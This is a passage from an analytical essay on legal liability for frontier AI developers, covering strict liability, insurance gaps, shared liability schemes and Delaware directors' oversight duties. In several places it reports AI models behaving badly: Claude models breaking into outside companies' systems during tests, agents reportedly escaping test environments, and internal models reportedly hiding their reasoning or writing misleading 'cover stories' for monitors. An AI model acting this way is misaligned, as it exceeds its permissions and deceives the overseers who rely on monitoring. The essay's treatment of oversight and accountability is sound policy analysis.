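The other half of Weil's proposal is strict liability. *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier development to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, both of which already carry strict liability. Weil favors it mainly because negligence may be too hard to prove. Someone hurt by a model would have to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and courts don't count a decision not to build the model as one. If nobody yet knows how to make a powerful system safe, there may be no such precaution.

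American courts generally treat an activity as abnormally dangerous if it is uncommon and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Judges could apply this test to AI without any new law. The result may depend on which activity the judge considers. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, but a developer would argue that AI is now as common as driving, which is true of using chatbots.

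Often several companies are involved. One may train a model, another adapt it and a third sell it to the public. Weil would have the judge decide which of those steps was abnormally dangerous and apply strict liability only to the companies that took them. The others would be liable only if they were negligent. In many states, the victim could collect full damages from any liable company, which could then recover part of the money from the other liable companies.

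Strict liability makes claims easier to win, but it doesn't give the developer more money to pay them. In the example, it also gives the developer a smaller incentive to buy the precaution than negligence does, $25 million instead of $50 million. Without punitive damages or some other source of money, strict liability would most help victims of accidents that the developer can afford to pay for.

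### What insurers will cover

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance before they train or deploy an advanced model, with the amount rising with the model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that couldn't find affordable coverage would have to wait. This gives the insurer, a more cautious party, a say in whether to proceed, which matters if a company's leaders think the risk is tiny or that they'll never face a lawsuit over a warning accident.

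The insurance market is far from able to do this. Weil told Filan that policies tend to top out at around $10 billion, although he assumed in his paper that companies could insure against losses of up to $1 trillion. He would start with a low limit and raise it for developers who prove they can get more cover. If developers could buy $100 billion of cover, ordinary compensatory damages would deal with harms up to that amount, and only larger risks would count toward punitive damages.

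An insurer also cares only about what it could lose. If it sells the example's developer a $10 billion policy, a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe gives it an expected loss of $1 million, so it has little reason to spend $5 million finding out whether the model could help make a pathogen. The punitive damages Weil proposes would give it a much better reason, because it might have to pay the $9.5 billion after a smaller accident. But California and New York generally don't let companies insure against punitive damages, so a legislature that wanted insurers to police AI developers would have to change that rule too.

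Insurers, however, have recently been seeking to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a news report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests for such exclusions. More than 60 insurers filed for them in 2026. Older policies, mostly written before companies used generative AI, generally still cover AI-related damage, but many will come up for renewal with the exclusions in place.

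A few insurers sell AI cover. Munich Re evaluated a mortgage-screening tool and insures its performance, and Beazley asks customers how they govern their use of AI before insuring them. These specialised policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover. If the example's developer had the same amount, its insurers' expected loss from the catastrophe would be $30,000.

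CSIS attributes the retreat mostly to missing information. Insurers can't see which models a customer runs or whether the customer has safeguards in place, and they have little data on how often AI causes losses. The possible losses are also too large and too closely connected. House fires in different cities are mostly independent, so premiums from a thousand houses can pay for the few that burn. If thousands of businesses rely on one model, a single fault could lead all of them to file claims in the same week.

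Better information would help with the ordinary risks. CSIS proposes a national database of AI incidents and licensed outside bodies to check safeguards, which would let insurers charge careful companies less. Fire insurers improved building safety in a similar way. But they had many fires to learn from, and no database can provide the frequency of a catastrophe that has never happened.

Anthropic gave investors a similar warning when it filed for a public share offering on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) quotes the company's statement that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage". *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company also said a single insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, might lack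 the capacity or expertise to cover the harm. The warning remained when Anthropic amended the filing on 10 November, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other nonprofits.

Companies list almost every conceivable risk in such documents, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning isn't a forecast, but it does show that Anthropic knows about the gap. Anthropic also says in the document that delaying a model for more safety tests could hurt its competitive position. A developer therefore bears the full cost of a delay but, if releasing the model without those tests causes enough harm, pays for only a small part of that harm.

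*Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurers didn't fully pay for its $1.5 billion settlement with authors, a much smaller bill than a catastrophe would bring. Anthropic has also given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses without limit, but these are worth no more than the company's assets.

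### Sharing the bill

Congress faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when insurers wouldn't cover the worst possible accident at a nuclear power plant. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as amended, the operator of a large reactor buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the large reactors in the country contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, in yearly instalments. The two layers together provide roughly $16 billion. The industry isn't liable for anything beyond that, and under the act Congress will decide what further help the victims need. Operators have never paid into the second layer, even after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, for which insurers paid about $71 million.

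The scheme guarantees victims some money quickly, but its cap on liability makes it a poor model for deterring an AI catastrophe. If the developer in the example owed at most $16 billion, its expected cost would fall from $50 million to $1.6 million. CSIS wants Congress to prepare such a backstop for AI losses that private insurers can't absorb, mainly so that businesses can keep adopting AI. That may be a good reason, but a low cap would weaken the developer's incentive to prevent a catastrophe unless the government charged for the backstop according to risk.

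Some proposals would keep the shared layer and drop the cap. Under shared residual liability, the developer that caused the catastrophe would pay first, and the other frontier developers would pay what it couldn't. With five developers worth $500 billion each, victims in the example could collect up to $2.5 trillion, a quarter of their losses.

The precaution would then save the other four $100 million between them, so they might offer to pay for part of it or press the developer to take it. But with the developer's own $25 million, the total saving is $125 million, still less than the $200 million cost. When a reader suggested making companies, programmers and operators jointly liable, Weil answered that this would raise the largest harm that could be paid for by less than a factor of ten, and that it does nothing if the legal system no longer works.

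Sharing liability might still be worthwhile because it gives experts a reason to watch each other. After Three Mile Island, nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants. The operators could cooperate fairly easily because most weren't competing for the same customers. But AI developers are direct rivals with valuable secrets, and inspections that led one company to delay another's model could look like an illegal agreement to limit competition. A law that made them share liability would have to specify what they could inspect and which decisions they could make together.

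### Is liability the right tool?

Weil and his critics agree that developers impose risks on people who never consented to them, but they disagree about how much tort law can do. Van der Merwe and colleagues would use it to fill gaps until the government regulates frontier AI properly. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) replied that liability addresses the central problem directly. Weil told Filan that even the leading companies don't know how to build safe systems, so the government can't just prescribe the right steps. Liability leaves the people with the most expertise to find those steps, and gives them a reason to wait six months for better safety tools if they aren't confident a system is safe. He also accepts safety rules, provided they don't displace tort claims.

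This is a good argument for the regime Weil wants, but a much weaker one for existing law, under which the developer in the example can ignore 95% of the expected loss. Until legislators enact something like his punitive damages, a rule requiring the precaution will do more to prevent the catastrophe than the threat of a lawsuit.

Ramakrishnan objects that the prospect of damages discourages developers from investigating risks. This objection becomes more serious as awards grow. A manager who thinks only about lawsuits might decide not to test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen if the results could later support a $9.5 billion award.

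Weil has a partial answer, since he would base the award on what the developer should have known as well as what it knew. Under strict liability, ignorance is also no defence to a claim for compensation. But a jury has to use the available evidence to decide what a developer should have known, and a developer that avoids testing leaves less evidence. Ramakrishnan seems right that liability needs to be combined with a duty to test. Once every developer has to run the same tests and give the results to someone outside the company, none can reduce its liability by staying ignorant.

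Dean Ball, a policy writer who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan in 2025, prefers to rely on contracts and keep tort liability narrow. Contracts have advantages when both sides know the business. A bank that licenses a model can negotiate in advance who pays if the model gives a customer bad advice, and the price will reflect their agreement. Broad liability could also make developers withdraw useful products, or leave the market to companies large enough to survive the lawsuits.

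In practice, contract terms often favour the developer. According to CSIS, AI vendors cap their liability in their contracts, which leaves the rest of the risk with the businesses that use the models and with those businesses' consumers. A large bank can bargain over that cap, but a small shop usually can't. Contracts don't help with an engineered pandemic, because the people who would die in it have no agreement with the developer. In their case, narrower liability would remove part of the developer's current $50 million incentive.

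## Directors' duty to oversee safety

Most of the claims described so far are against the developer as a company. Its directors, who appoint the chief executive and approve the largest decisions, also have legal duties. Under Delaware law, these include monitoring the company's central risks. American courts generally settle disputes about a company's internal affairs under the law of the state that chartered it. Roughly two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies have Delaware charters, according to Meson, a lawyer at a New York investment bank. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* reports that almost all the companies closest to building AI that improves itself have them too. SpaceX, which moved to Texas in 2024, is an exception.

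### Care, loyalty and business judgment

Directors owe the company and its shareholders, but not the public, a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and think before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company's benefit rather than their own.

Courts seldom review whether a board decided well. Under the business judgment rule, a judge presumes that directors without a conflict of interest acted in good faith and on reasonable information, and leaves their decision alone unless a shareholder shows otherwise. If a board reads the safety team's report, hears the objections and releases the model anyway, the rule will normally protect the directors even if the model causes a disaster. One reason for the rule is that shareholders can spread their money over many companies, so they want each board to take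 risks that pay off on average. This reason is weaker for a catastrophe, which would damage all of a shareholder's investments at once.

Directors who breach the duty of care rarely have to pay damages. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held directors liable for approving the sale of their company at a two-hour meeting, after the chief executive had described the deal for about 20 minutes. The following year, the state legislature let companies add an exculpation clause to their charters that excuses directors from paying damages for careless decisions. Most large companies now have one. The clause can't excuse disloyalty, bad faith or knowing violations of the law.

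A shareholder who wants damages from a director usually has to prove bad faith, which depends on what the director knew. A director who skims a safety report and misses its main warning has been careless, but one who understands the warning and tells the staff to stop sending such reports has acted in bad faith.

### Two ways to breach the oversight duty

The duty is also called the *Caremark* duty, after *In re Caremark* (1996). Caremark, a healthcare company, had paid about $250 million after federal investigators looked into its payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice the problem. The judge, Chancellor William Allen, thought their case was weak and approved a settlement that brought no money. But he wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for bringing such problems to their attention.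 He called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win.

The Delaware Supreme Court turned his remarks into a test in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors breach the duty if they either

- completely fail to set up a system of reporting or controls, or
- set one up but consciously fail to monitor it, for example by ignoring red flags, which are signs that something is seriously wrong.

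In either case, directors are liable only if they knew they weren't doing their job. The court treated this knowing neglect as disloyalty, so an exculpation clause doesn't cover it. The shareholders in *Stone* lost. Their bank had paid $50 million in penalties because employees failed to report suspicious transactions, but it had a compliance programme, and the board received regular reports about it. A monitoring system can therefore fail badly without the directors having breached their duty.

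### Ice cream and aircraft

Shareholders rarely got far with these claims until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). In 2015, Blue Bell, which makes only ice cream, had an outbreak of listeria bacteria that killed three people. The company recalled all its products, stopped production and laid off more than a third of its workers. Its managers had known about positive tests for listeria, but the board's minutes recorded no discussion of them.

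The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no procedure requiring managers to report on it. As Meson points out, the shareholders didn't need to show that the directors had received and ignored a specific warning. Blue Bell said it had followed government food rules. The court answered that managers can follow the rules without the board monitoring anything. It also said food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold one kind of food. The case settled for $60 million.

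Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In *In re Boeing* (2021), a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears disputes about companies, let shareholders pursue both kinds of breach. Boeing's board had an audit committee for general risk but, as Eichenberger, Rotenberg and Sabatier explain in *Artificial Intelligence*, no reporting system specifically for aircraft safety. Managers told the directors about safety when they chose to, and employees' safety complaints had no regular route to the board. After the first crash, the directors allegedly treated the crash mainly as a public relations problem and let the aircraft keep flying.

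Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million. Their insurers paid the money to Boeing rather than to the victims' families, because the claim belonged to the company. The settlement also required Boeing to appoint a director with experience in aviation safety and to create an ombudsman's office for employees' concerns.

These rulings only allowed the cases to continue, and no court found after a trial that the directors had acted in bad faith. But the rulings show that a board can commit the first kind of breach by relying on managers to decide when it needs to hear about the company's most important risk.

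Officers, the senior managers who run the company day to day, also owe an oversight duty. The Court of Chancery held this in *In re McDonald's* (2023), where the company's former head of human resources had allegedly ignored sexual harassment and committed it himself. Each officer is responsible mainly for their own area. At an AI developer, the head of safety would have to report serious problems to the board, and the executive in charge of training would have to report those that arose in training. The judge later dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors because they had responded to the warnings, for example by hiring consultants and revising the company's policies.

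### Business risk and illegality

The oversight duty is much weaker when the risk is purely commercial. In *In re Citigroup* (2009), shareholders alleged that the bank's directors had ignored signs of trouble in the mortgage market. The judge dismissed the claim, reasoning that directors are supposed to take business risks and that a court can't easily tell whether a loss came from poor oversight or from a risk that turned out badly.

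In the SolarWinds case, *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), the court treated cybersecurity similarly. Hackers had hidden malicious code in an update to the company's software and used it to enter the networks of thousands of customers, including federal agencies. The board had assigned cybersecurity to two committees, but the shareholders alleged that neither had reported to the full board about it for more than two years. The judge dismissed the case because the company had broken no law and because the committees were evidence against bad faith, even though they hadn't done much. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed.

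Lawyers disagree about whether the decision allows directors to be held liable for a business risk when no law was broken. Eichenberger and colleagues read it as allowing a claim only if the failure of oversight was also illegal. Harvard's *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management* points out that the judge could "envision an extreme hypothetical" in which directors would be liable without any illegality, and suggests that some AI risks may be extreme enough. The decision does contain that wording, and a model that might cause a catastrophe is about as extreme as a case could be. But no board has yet lost on this basis, and a shareholder would still have to prove that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty.

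Directors have no discretion to break the law. *In re Massey Energy* (2011) arose after an explosion killed 29 miners at a coal mine whose owner had a long record of safety violations. The judge wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers". Directors who knowingly let a company break the law for profit are disloyal to it, even if they sincerely expect shareholders to gain.

A statute can therefore matter to directors even if its fines are small. Suppose a law requires a safety test that costs $20 million and sets a $1 million fine for skipping it. A board that considered only profit would skip the test and pay the fine. Under *Massey*, directors who knowingly made that choice would be acting in bad faith, and neither the business judgment rule nor their exculpation clause would protect them.

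### When a safety failure is also a compliance failure

Before California passed SB 53, a developer's decision to skip a catastrophic-risk assessment would have looked much like SolarWinds' weak cybersecurity. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A developer that skips such an assessment may now be breaking the law, which brings the case closer to *Marchand* and *Boeing*. Stanford Law School therefore advises a company's lawyers to present AI safety to the board as a legal obligation. It also warns that a missed report to the state would be only one fact among several and wouldn't prove bad faith.

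The Stanford post says that a board that heard about SB 53 and ignored it has a bad faith problem, but a board whose lawyers never mentioned the law does not. This seems too generous to the uninformed board. Directors of a frontier developer know that safety laws exist, and if they have no procedure at all for learning what those laws require, a judge could treat that as the first kind of breach. Otherwise, a company's lawyers could protect the board by telling it nothing.

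How much a statute helps also depends on what the company has promised under it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange between Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin complained that Anthropic had written a separate "frontier compliance framework" that was weaker than its voluntary safety policy and did not bind the company at all on models it used internally. Amodei defended this, along with changes to the voluntary policy, as necessary for flexibility. That flexibility may well be necessary, but if a company breaks a promise that appears only in its voluntary policy, its directors can more easily call the matter a business risk.

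### Is safety mission-critical for an AI developer?

No court has decided whether directors' duty to oversee safety applies to AI development. Stanford Law School considers such a duty plausible for a company whose main product depends on self-improving AI, but notes that *Marchand* concerned an immediate physical danger in a regulated industry and that Delaware judges haven't automatically extended the ruling to software.

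Anthropic's description of its business would help a shareholder here. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), reads the company's prospectus to mean that its core plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, and that the company expects to lose to rivals without it. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*. A company that depends this heavily on a process would struggle to argue that controlling that process is a side issue.

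Google's directors have a better argument against an oversight claim, since most of the company's revenue comes from advertising. But these claims aren't limited to companies that sell only one product. In *Teamsters v. Chou* (2020), the court let a claim proceed against directors of AmerisourceBergen, a large drug distributor, over one subsidiary that illegally repackaged cancer drugs. The penalties came to $885 million.

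### What a monitoring system would contain

Delaware courts leave the design of the system to the board, and directors don't need to understand how a language model works. But after *Boeing*, a frontier developer's board should at least have a committee whose written duties include catastrophic risk, and a fixed schedule for managers to report to it. MoFo's *Red Flags Everywhere!*, a law firm's guide for directors, suggests that these reports will often be quarterly. The board of a developer that trains several models a year would probably also want a report before each large training run and each release. Safety researchers need a way to reach directors without going through the executives whose plans they are criticising.

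Stanford Law School adds three technical controls for systems that can change themselves: a person must approve sensitive actions, the system must run in an isolated environment, and nobody should be able to alter the logs. Directors should require managers to report whether these controls exist and work, though directors wouldn't operate the controls themselves.

Some AI developers already have parts of an oversight system in place. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers reviewing models before internal use, monitoring what they do inside the company, and blocking dangerous actions. Fortune reports that OpenAI's nonprofit parent has a safety committee that can veto safety-related decisions. Developers with arrangements like these are in a much better position than Blue Bell was, and a claim that they have no system at all would probably fail. A shareholder would have to show that directors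 ignored problems the system revealed or knew it wasn't working.

The timing of a board's review matters because a model can do damage before its release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic in August 2026 described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used "heavily" for coding and other work. The company had no plans to release the model, so a board that reviewed models only at release would not have reviewed it.

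Details that sound too technical for directors can also be important. After Claude models broke into outside companies' systems during security tests, Rep. Casar's office published a letter asking Anthropic whether anyone had collected the network logs from those tests and who was responsible for reviewing them. According to the letter, Anthropic had not answered when asked before. Directors don't need to read network logs themselves, but they should know who is responsible for reviewing them.

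### When the monitoring itself fails

AI developers increasingly use AI to monitor AI, which creates a new kind of red flag. Pierluigi Matera, a law professor, argues in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that directors still breach the duty only through bad faith, and that they can't consciously ignore a warning that never appeared. But the relevant evidence changes. If directors learn that an automated monitor is missing problems, or that its results don't match what regulators and whistleblowers report, they have to reconsider whether to rely on it, and even a fall in the number of alerts can be a bad sign.

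When Anthropic investigated the break-ins, it first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no other cases as serious. The missed incident was a red flag about the search method, and widening the search was the kind of response that Matera's argument calls for.

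But Claude was reviewing the conduct of Claude models. Using Claude may be the only practical way to read 9.2 million transcripts. Delaware law lets directors rely in good faith on experts and officers, but it doesn't protect blind reliance, so a board should ask how often people check Claude's judgments and how many mistakes they find.

### Red flags at AI developers

To support an oversight claim, a warning must reach the directors and be clearly connected to the harm that follows. Public warnings about AI developers vary a lot in how well they would meet this test.

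The most useful source for a shareholder is probably a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic had reported that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developer didn't intend, was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples Anthropic had withheld from the public also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

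A director who has read this warning can't later say that the monitoring seemed reliable. The main reason for thinking the risk low will disappear as models become more capable, so the warning becomes more serious if nothing improves. But the review doesn't suggest bad faith so far. Anthropic gave METR its internal report and let METR publish the conclusions unchanged, although it could have vetoed or redacted the review.

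In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research. Directors should ask who decides whether the company has crossed such a threshold, and whether that person loses anything by saying it has.

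Changes to a threshold deserve the same attention. Anthropic's trigger for novel biological and chemical weapons once covered AI that could "significantly help" an attacker. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The company, also according to the article, says its models may give significant help but don't meet the new test. A company may have good reasons to revise a badly drafted threshold, but if it does so just as its models reach the old one, the board should record its reasons.

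Outsiders often can't judge these questions themselves. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), explaining that the evidence could help other developers move faster. That commercial concern is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to Anthropic's directors, who can ask to see everything.

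Staff warnings are harder to assess. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at the two companies, who said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely and that some feared executives would put profit first. Fortune (2026) had earlier quoted an AI researcher who said "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

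OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and that it had delayed part of the training of a recent model to improve security. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI also slowed the release of its Astra model in August because the model might pose critical cybersecurity risks. Anthropic said that month that it didn't need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its own report.

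Fears that people voice anonymously in the press are weak evidence of directors' bad faith, because they don't show what anyone told the board or identify a law the company was breaking. A memo from the head of safety to the directors would be much stronger evidence. But one claim in the Axios report is specific enough to investigate. Its sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If so, monitors that read a model's reasoning may miss what they are supposed to catch. Directors who have heard this claim should ask whether it is true at their company and what the company uses instead of these monitors.

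### What the minutes would show

Board minutes are often the best evidence of what directors knew, and shareholders can sometimes get them before suing. Good minutes would record who presented a safety report, how it described the risk, what the directors asked, what they decided, and when they would check that the decision had been carried out. They don't need to show that the board took the most cautious option.

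The oversight duty gives companies a reason to record their discussions of safety. Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of tort damages can discourage companies from keeping such records, but having none also puts directors at legal risk. The lack of any safety discussion in Blue Bell's board minutes was a large part of the case against its directors.

Lawyers can draft minutes that make a brief conversation look like careful supervision, but courts can sometimes look past the minutes to what directors did. In *Hughes v. Hu* (2020), a vehicle parts maker had an audit committee, but it met only when the law required it to and didn't follow up on auditors' warnings for years. The judge let the case proceed because the committee provided oversight in appearance only. A pattern of short meetings before large releases could likewise allow a suit against an AI developer's directors to proceed.

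### Harm to outsiders

The oversight duty protects the company. The deaths in *Marchand* mattered legally because they led to a recall, layoffs and a shortage of cash at Blue Bell. If a developer harms people without losing money, its shareholders have no loss to recover. In the invented example, almost nobody can sue over the 100 million losses of $3 each, so a board could ignore them.

Catastrophic risk has the same problem. The $200 million precaution would save the developer at most $50 million in expected damages. Suppose the directors commission an excellent report on the risk, discuss it for a day and decide that the precaution isn't worth buying. They have satisfied the oversight duty by monitoring the risk, and the business judgment rule protects their informed decision.

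Shareholders also can't base a claim against directors on the damage a catastrophe would do to their other investments. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Meta shareholder argued that the company's directors should consider the harm its products did to the wider economy, because most investors own shares in many companies. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case, holding that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that company and needn't protect the shareholders' other investments.

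A company's charter can widen what its directors must consider, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that Anthropic's charter does this. For an ordinary company, the most direct solution is a law that requires the precaution. Under *Massey*, the directors in the example then couldn't knowingly break that law to save the difference between $200 million and $50 million.

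## How shareholders can enforce the duty before release

A claim that directors neglected their oversight duty belongs to the company, and the directors normally decide whether the company sues. Few boards would sue their own members, so Delaware law allows a derivative suit, in which a shareholder brings the company's claim on its behalf. Any damages go to the company.

Suppose the developer in the invented example is a Delaware company, and a pension fund holds shares in it. The fund reads that some of the developer's AI agents escaped from a test environment, much as Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other nonprofits allege happened at OpenAI. The developer plans to release its next model in three months without taking the $200 million precaution. The fund wants to know whether the board ever discussed the danger. If the board didn't, the fund wants to make it act before the release.

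### Getting the board's records

The fund could sue at once, but a derivative complaint in Delaware has to state specific facts about the directors, and news reports seldom contain them. So the fund starts with section 220 of Delaware's corporation law, which lets a shareholder inspect certain records for a proper purpose. The fund sends the company a sworn written demand. If the company refuses, or doesn't answer within five business days, the fund can ask the Court of Chancery to order the inspection.

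Investigating wrongdoing is a proper purpose if the shareholder has a credible basis for suspecting it, which takes much less than proof. In *AmerisourceBergen v. Lebanon County Employees' Retirement Fund* (2020), shareholders wanted to know how the drug distributor's board had handled suspicious opioid orders, and they relied on government investigations and lawsuits as their credible basis. The company argued that they also had to show wrongdoing they could successfully sue over, but the Delaware Supreme Court disagreed. The pension fund that holds shares in the AI developer would probably meet the test if the developer had admitted the escape or a regulator was investigating it.

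Delaware's legislature made inspection harder in March 2025 by passing SB 21. Many people saw the law as an attempt to win back companies thinking of leaving the state, according to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026). The statute now lists the records a shareholder can normally see, mainly the charter, the bylaws, board and committee minutes, and the papers directors received for their decisions. Judges used to order companies to hand over emails when the formal records weren't enough. Now, if a company kept no minutes, a judge can order it to produce whatever records served the same function. To get anything else, the fund needs a compelling reason and clear and convincing evidence that the record is essential.

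The fund therefore probably can't see a safety researcher's message to an executive if the message never reached the board. That limit matters less than a second one, because an oversight claim depends on what the directors themselves knew. The statute covers board papers only "in connection with actions taken", so if the directors received an alarming report and did nothing, the company could argue that the statute doesn't cover the report. But ignoring such a report is one of the ways directors breach the duty, so judges have good reason to read those words broadly.

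In February 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld parts of SB 21 in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy*. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026) explains that the case concerned the law's protection for deals in which directors or controlling shareholders have a conflict of interest. The ruling suggests that the court won't lightly strike down the legislature's changes, but it didn't concern inspection.

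### Showing that the board can't decide for itself

Suppose the minutes show one discussion of safety in two years, and the board papers include a memo from the head of safety warning that agents could escape. The fund must now either ask the board to sue or show that asking would be futile. Asking is usually a mistake, because a shareholder who asks concedes that the board can consider the request impartially. A court will then respect a refusal unless the directors refused in bad faith or without properly investigating.

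The test for futility comes from *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (2021). Facebook had spent more than $20 million defending a plan to issue new shares, which it then abandoned, and a pension fund wanted the directors to repay the company. The Delaware Supreme Court told judges to ask three questions about each member of the board at the time of the complaint:

- Did the director gain a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct?
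- Is the director substantially likely to be liable for it?
- Does the director lack independence from someone who gained such a benefit or is likely to be liable?

If the answer to at least one question is yes for at least half of the directors, the shareholder doesn't have to ask the board to sue. The union's fund lost. An exculpation clause protected Facebook's directors from paying damages for carelessness, so alleging carelessness didn't make any of them likely to be liable.

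The fund in the example would rely mainly on the question about liability, so it would have to show probable bad faith director by director. If the developer has nine directors, the fund needs to show this for five if it relies on liability alone. Suppose exactly five received the memo. If a newcomer replaces one of the five before the fund sues, only four directors are likely to be liable, and the case ends unless one of the others lacks independence. A change in the board can therefore block a suit, even if nobody intended that result.

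The developer will respond with a motion to dismiss. At this stage the judge assumes that the fund's specific allegations are true and draws reasonable inferences in its favour. Showing that the board had only one discussion in two years might not be enough, because SolarWinds' directors won after allegedly hearing nothing about cybersecurity for longer than that. The memo is much better evidence, especially if the minutes record no response to it. If the fund defeats the motion, it can demand emails and question the directors under oath, and companies often settle at that point. As a last defence, the board can appoint a committee of independent directors to investigate and ask the judge to end the case.

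### What has the company lost?

The fund also has to show that the company lost something, as the shareholders of Blue Bell and Boeing could. In the example, the developer may have spent $5 million investigating the escape and repairing its systems, and the fund can try to recover that. It can't recover anything for the risk of a catastrophe, because that risk hasn't cost the company any money and a catastrophe would mostly hurt other people.

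A $5 million claim can still change how a company behaves, because a settlement can include reforms as well as money. The fund could offer to settle for a board committee on catastrophic risk and a right for safety staff to speak to the committee directly. Those reforms would apply to every later model. But the fund has this bargaining power only because an incident has already caused a loss. If a developer had equally poor oversight but no incident, it would have no loss, and its shareholders would probably have no credible basis for demanding its records.

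### Asking for an order instead of money

An injunction looks more promising because it is meant to prevent a loss. The Court of Chancery grants injunctions regularly, mostly in merger disputes, where shareholders sue after a deal is announced and before it closes. The court can also act quickly. When Twitter sued Elon Musk in July 2022 to make him complete his purchase of the company, the court scheduled a trial for October. An exculpation clause excuses directors only from damages, so in principle a judge could still stop a release that the board had approved carelessly.

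Directors who were merely careless aren't likely to owe damages, so under the futility test the board can still decide whether the company should sue, and it will decide against it. The fund therefore has to allege bad faith even if it wants no money. It also has to show that the company faces irreparable harm. A $10 trillion catastrophe would destroy a developer worth $500 billion, but the chance is 1 in 10,000, and a judge would probably treat the decision to take that risk as a business judgment.

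The fund's position is much better if the release would be illegal. Directors who knowingly skip a safety test that a statute requires act in bad faith under *Massey*, and the company has no legitimate interest in going ahead. The law professor Kent Greenfield suggests a more direct route in *Ultra Vires Lives!* (2001). Delaware charters typically let companies do any *lawful* act, so he argues that an unlawful act is beyond a company's powers and that shareholders can ask a court to stop it. Such a claim would challenge the company's act rather than its directors' good faith, so it might avoid the futility test. Courts have hardly tested the idea, but it would let one shareholder enforce a safety law before release even if the legislature had given the public no right to sue.

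### Years against months

Without an expedited hearing, the fund has little chance of finishing its case before the release. The AmerisourceBergen shareholders demanded records in May 2019 and waited until December 2020 for the Supreme Court's ruling. They filed their derivative suit a year later. A judge dismissed it in December 2022, and the Supreme Court revived it in December 2023. It settled in 2025 for about $111 million, roughly six years after the first demand.

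The Boeing case was unusually quick. The ruling that let it proceed came two and a half years after the second crash, and the settlement followed within months. But leading AI developers now release new models every few months. At one model every three months, a developer would release ten in the time Boeing's shareholders took to get past the motion to dismiss, and 24 in the time AmerisourceBergen's took to settle. The developer would probably release the model that worried the pension fund while the fund was still arguing over board minutes.

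The prospect of a suit can influence a board before anyone sues. Directors who know that a court may read their minutes in three years have a reason to ask about the memo now. This works only if they expect a shareholder to be willing to sue.

### Who holds the shares

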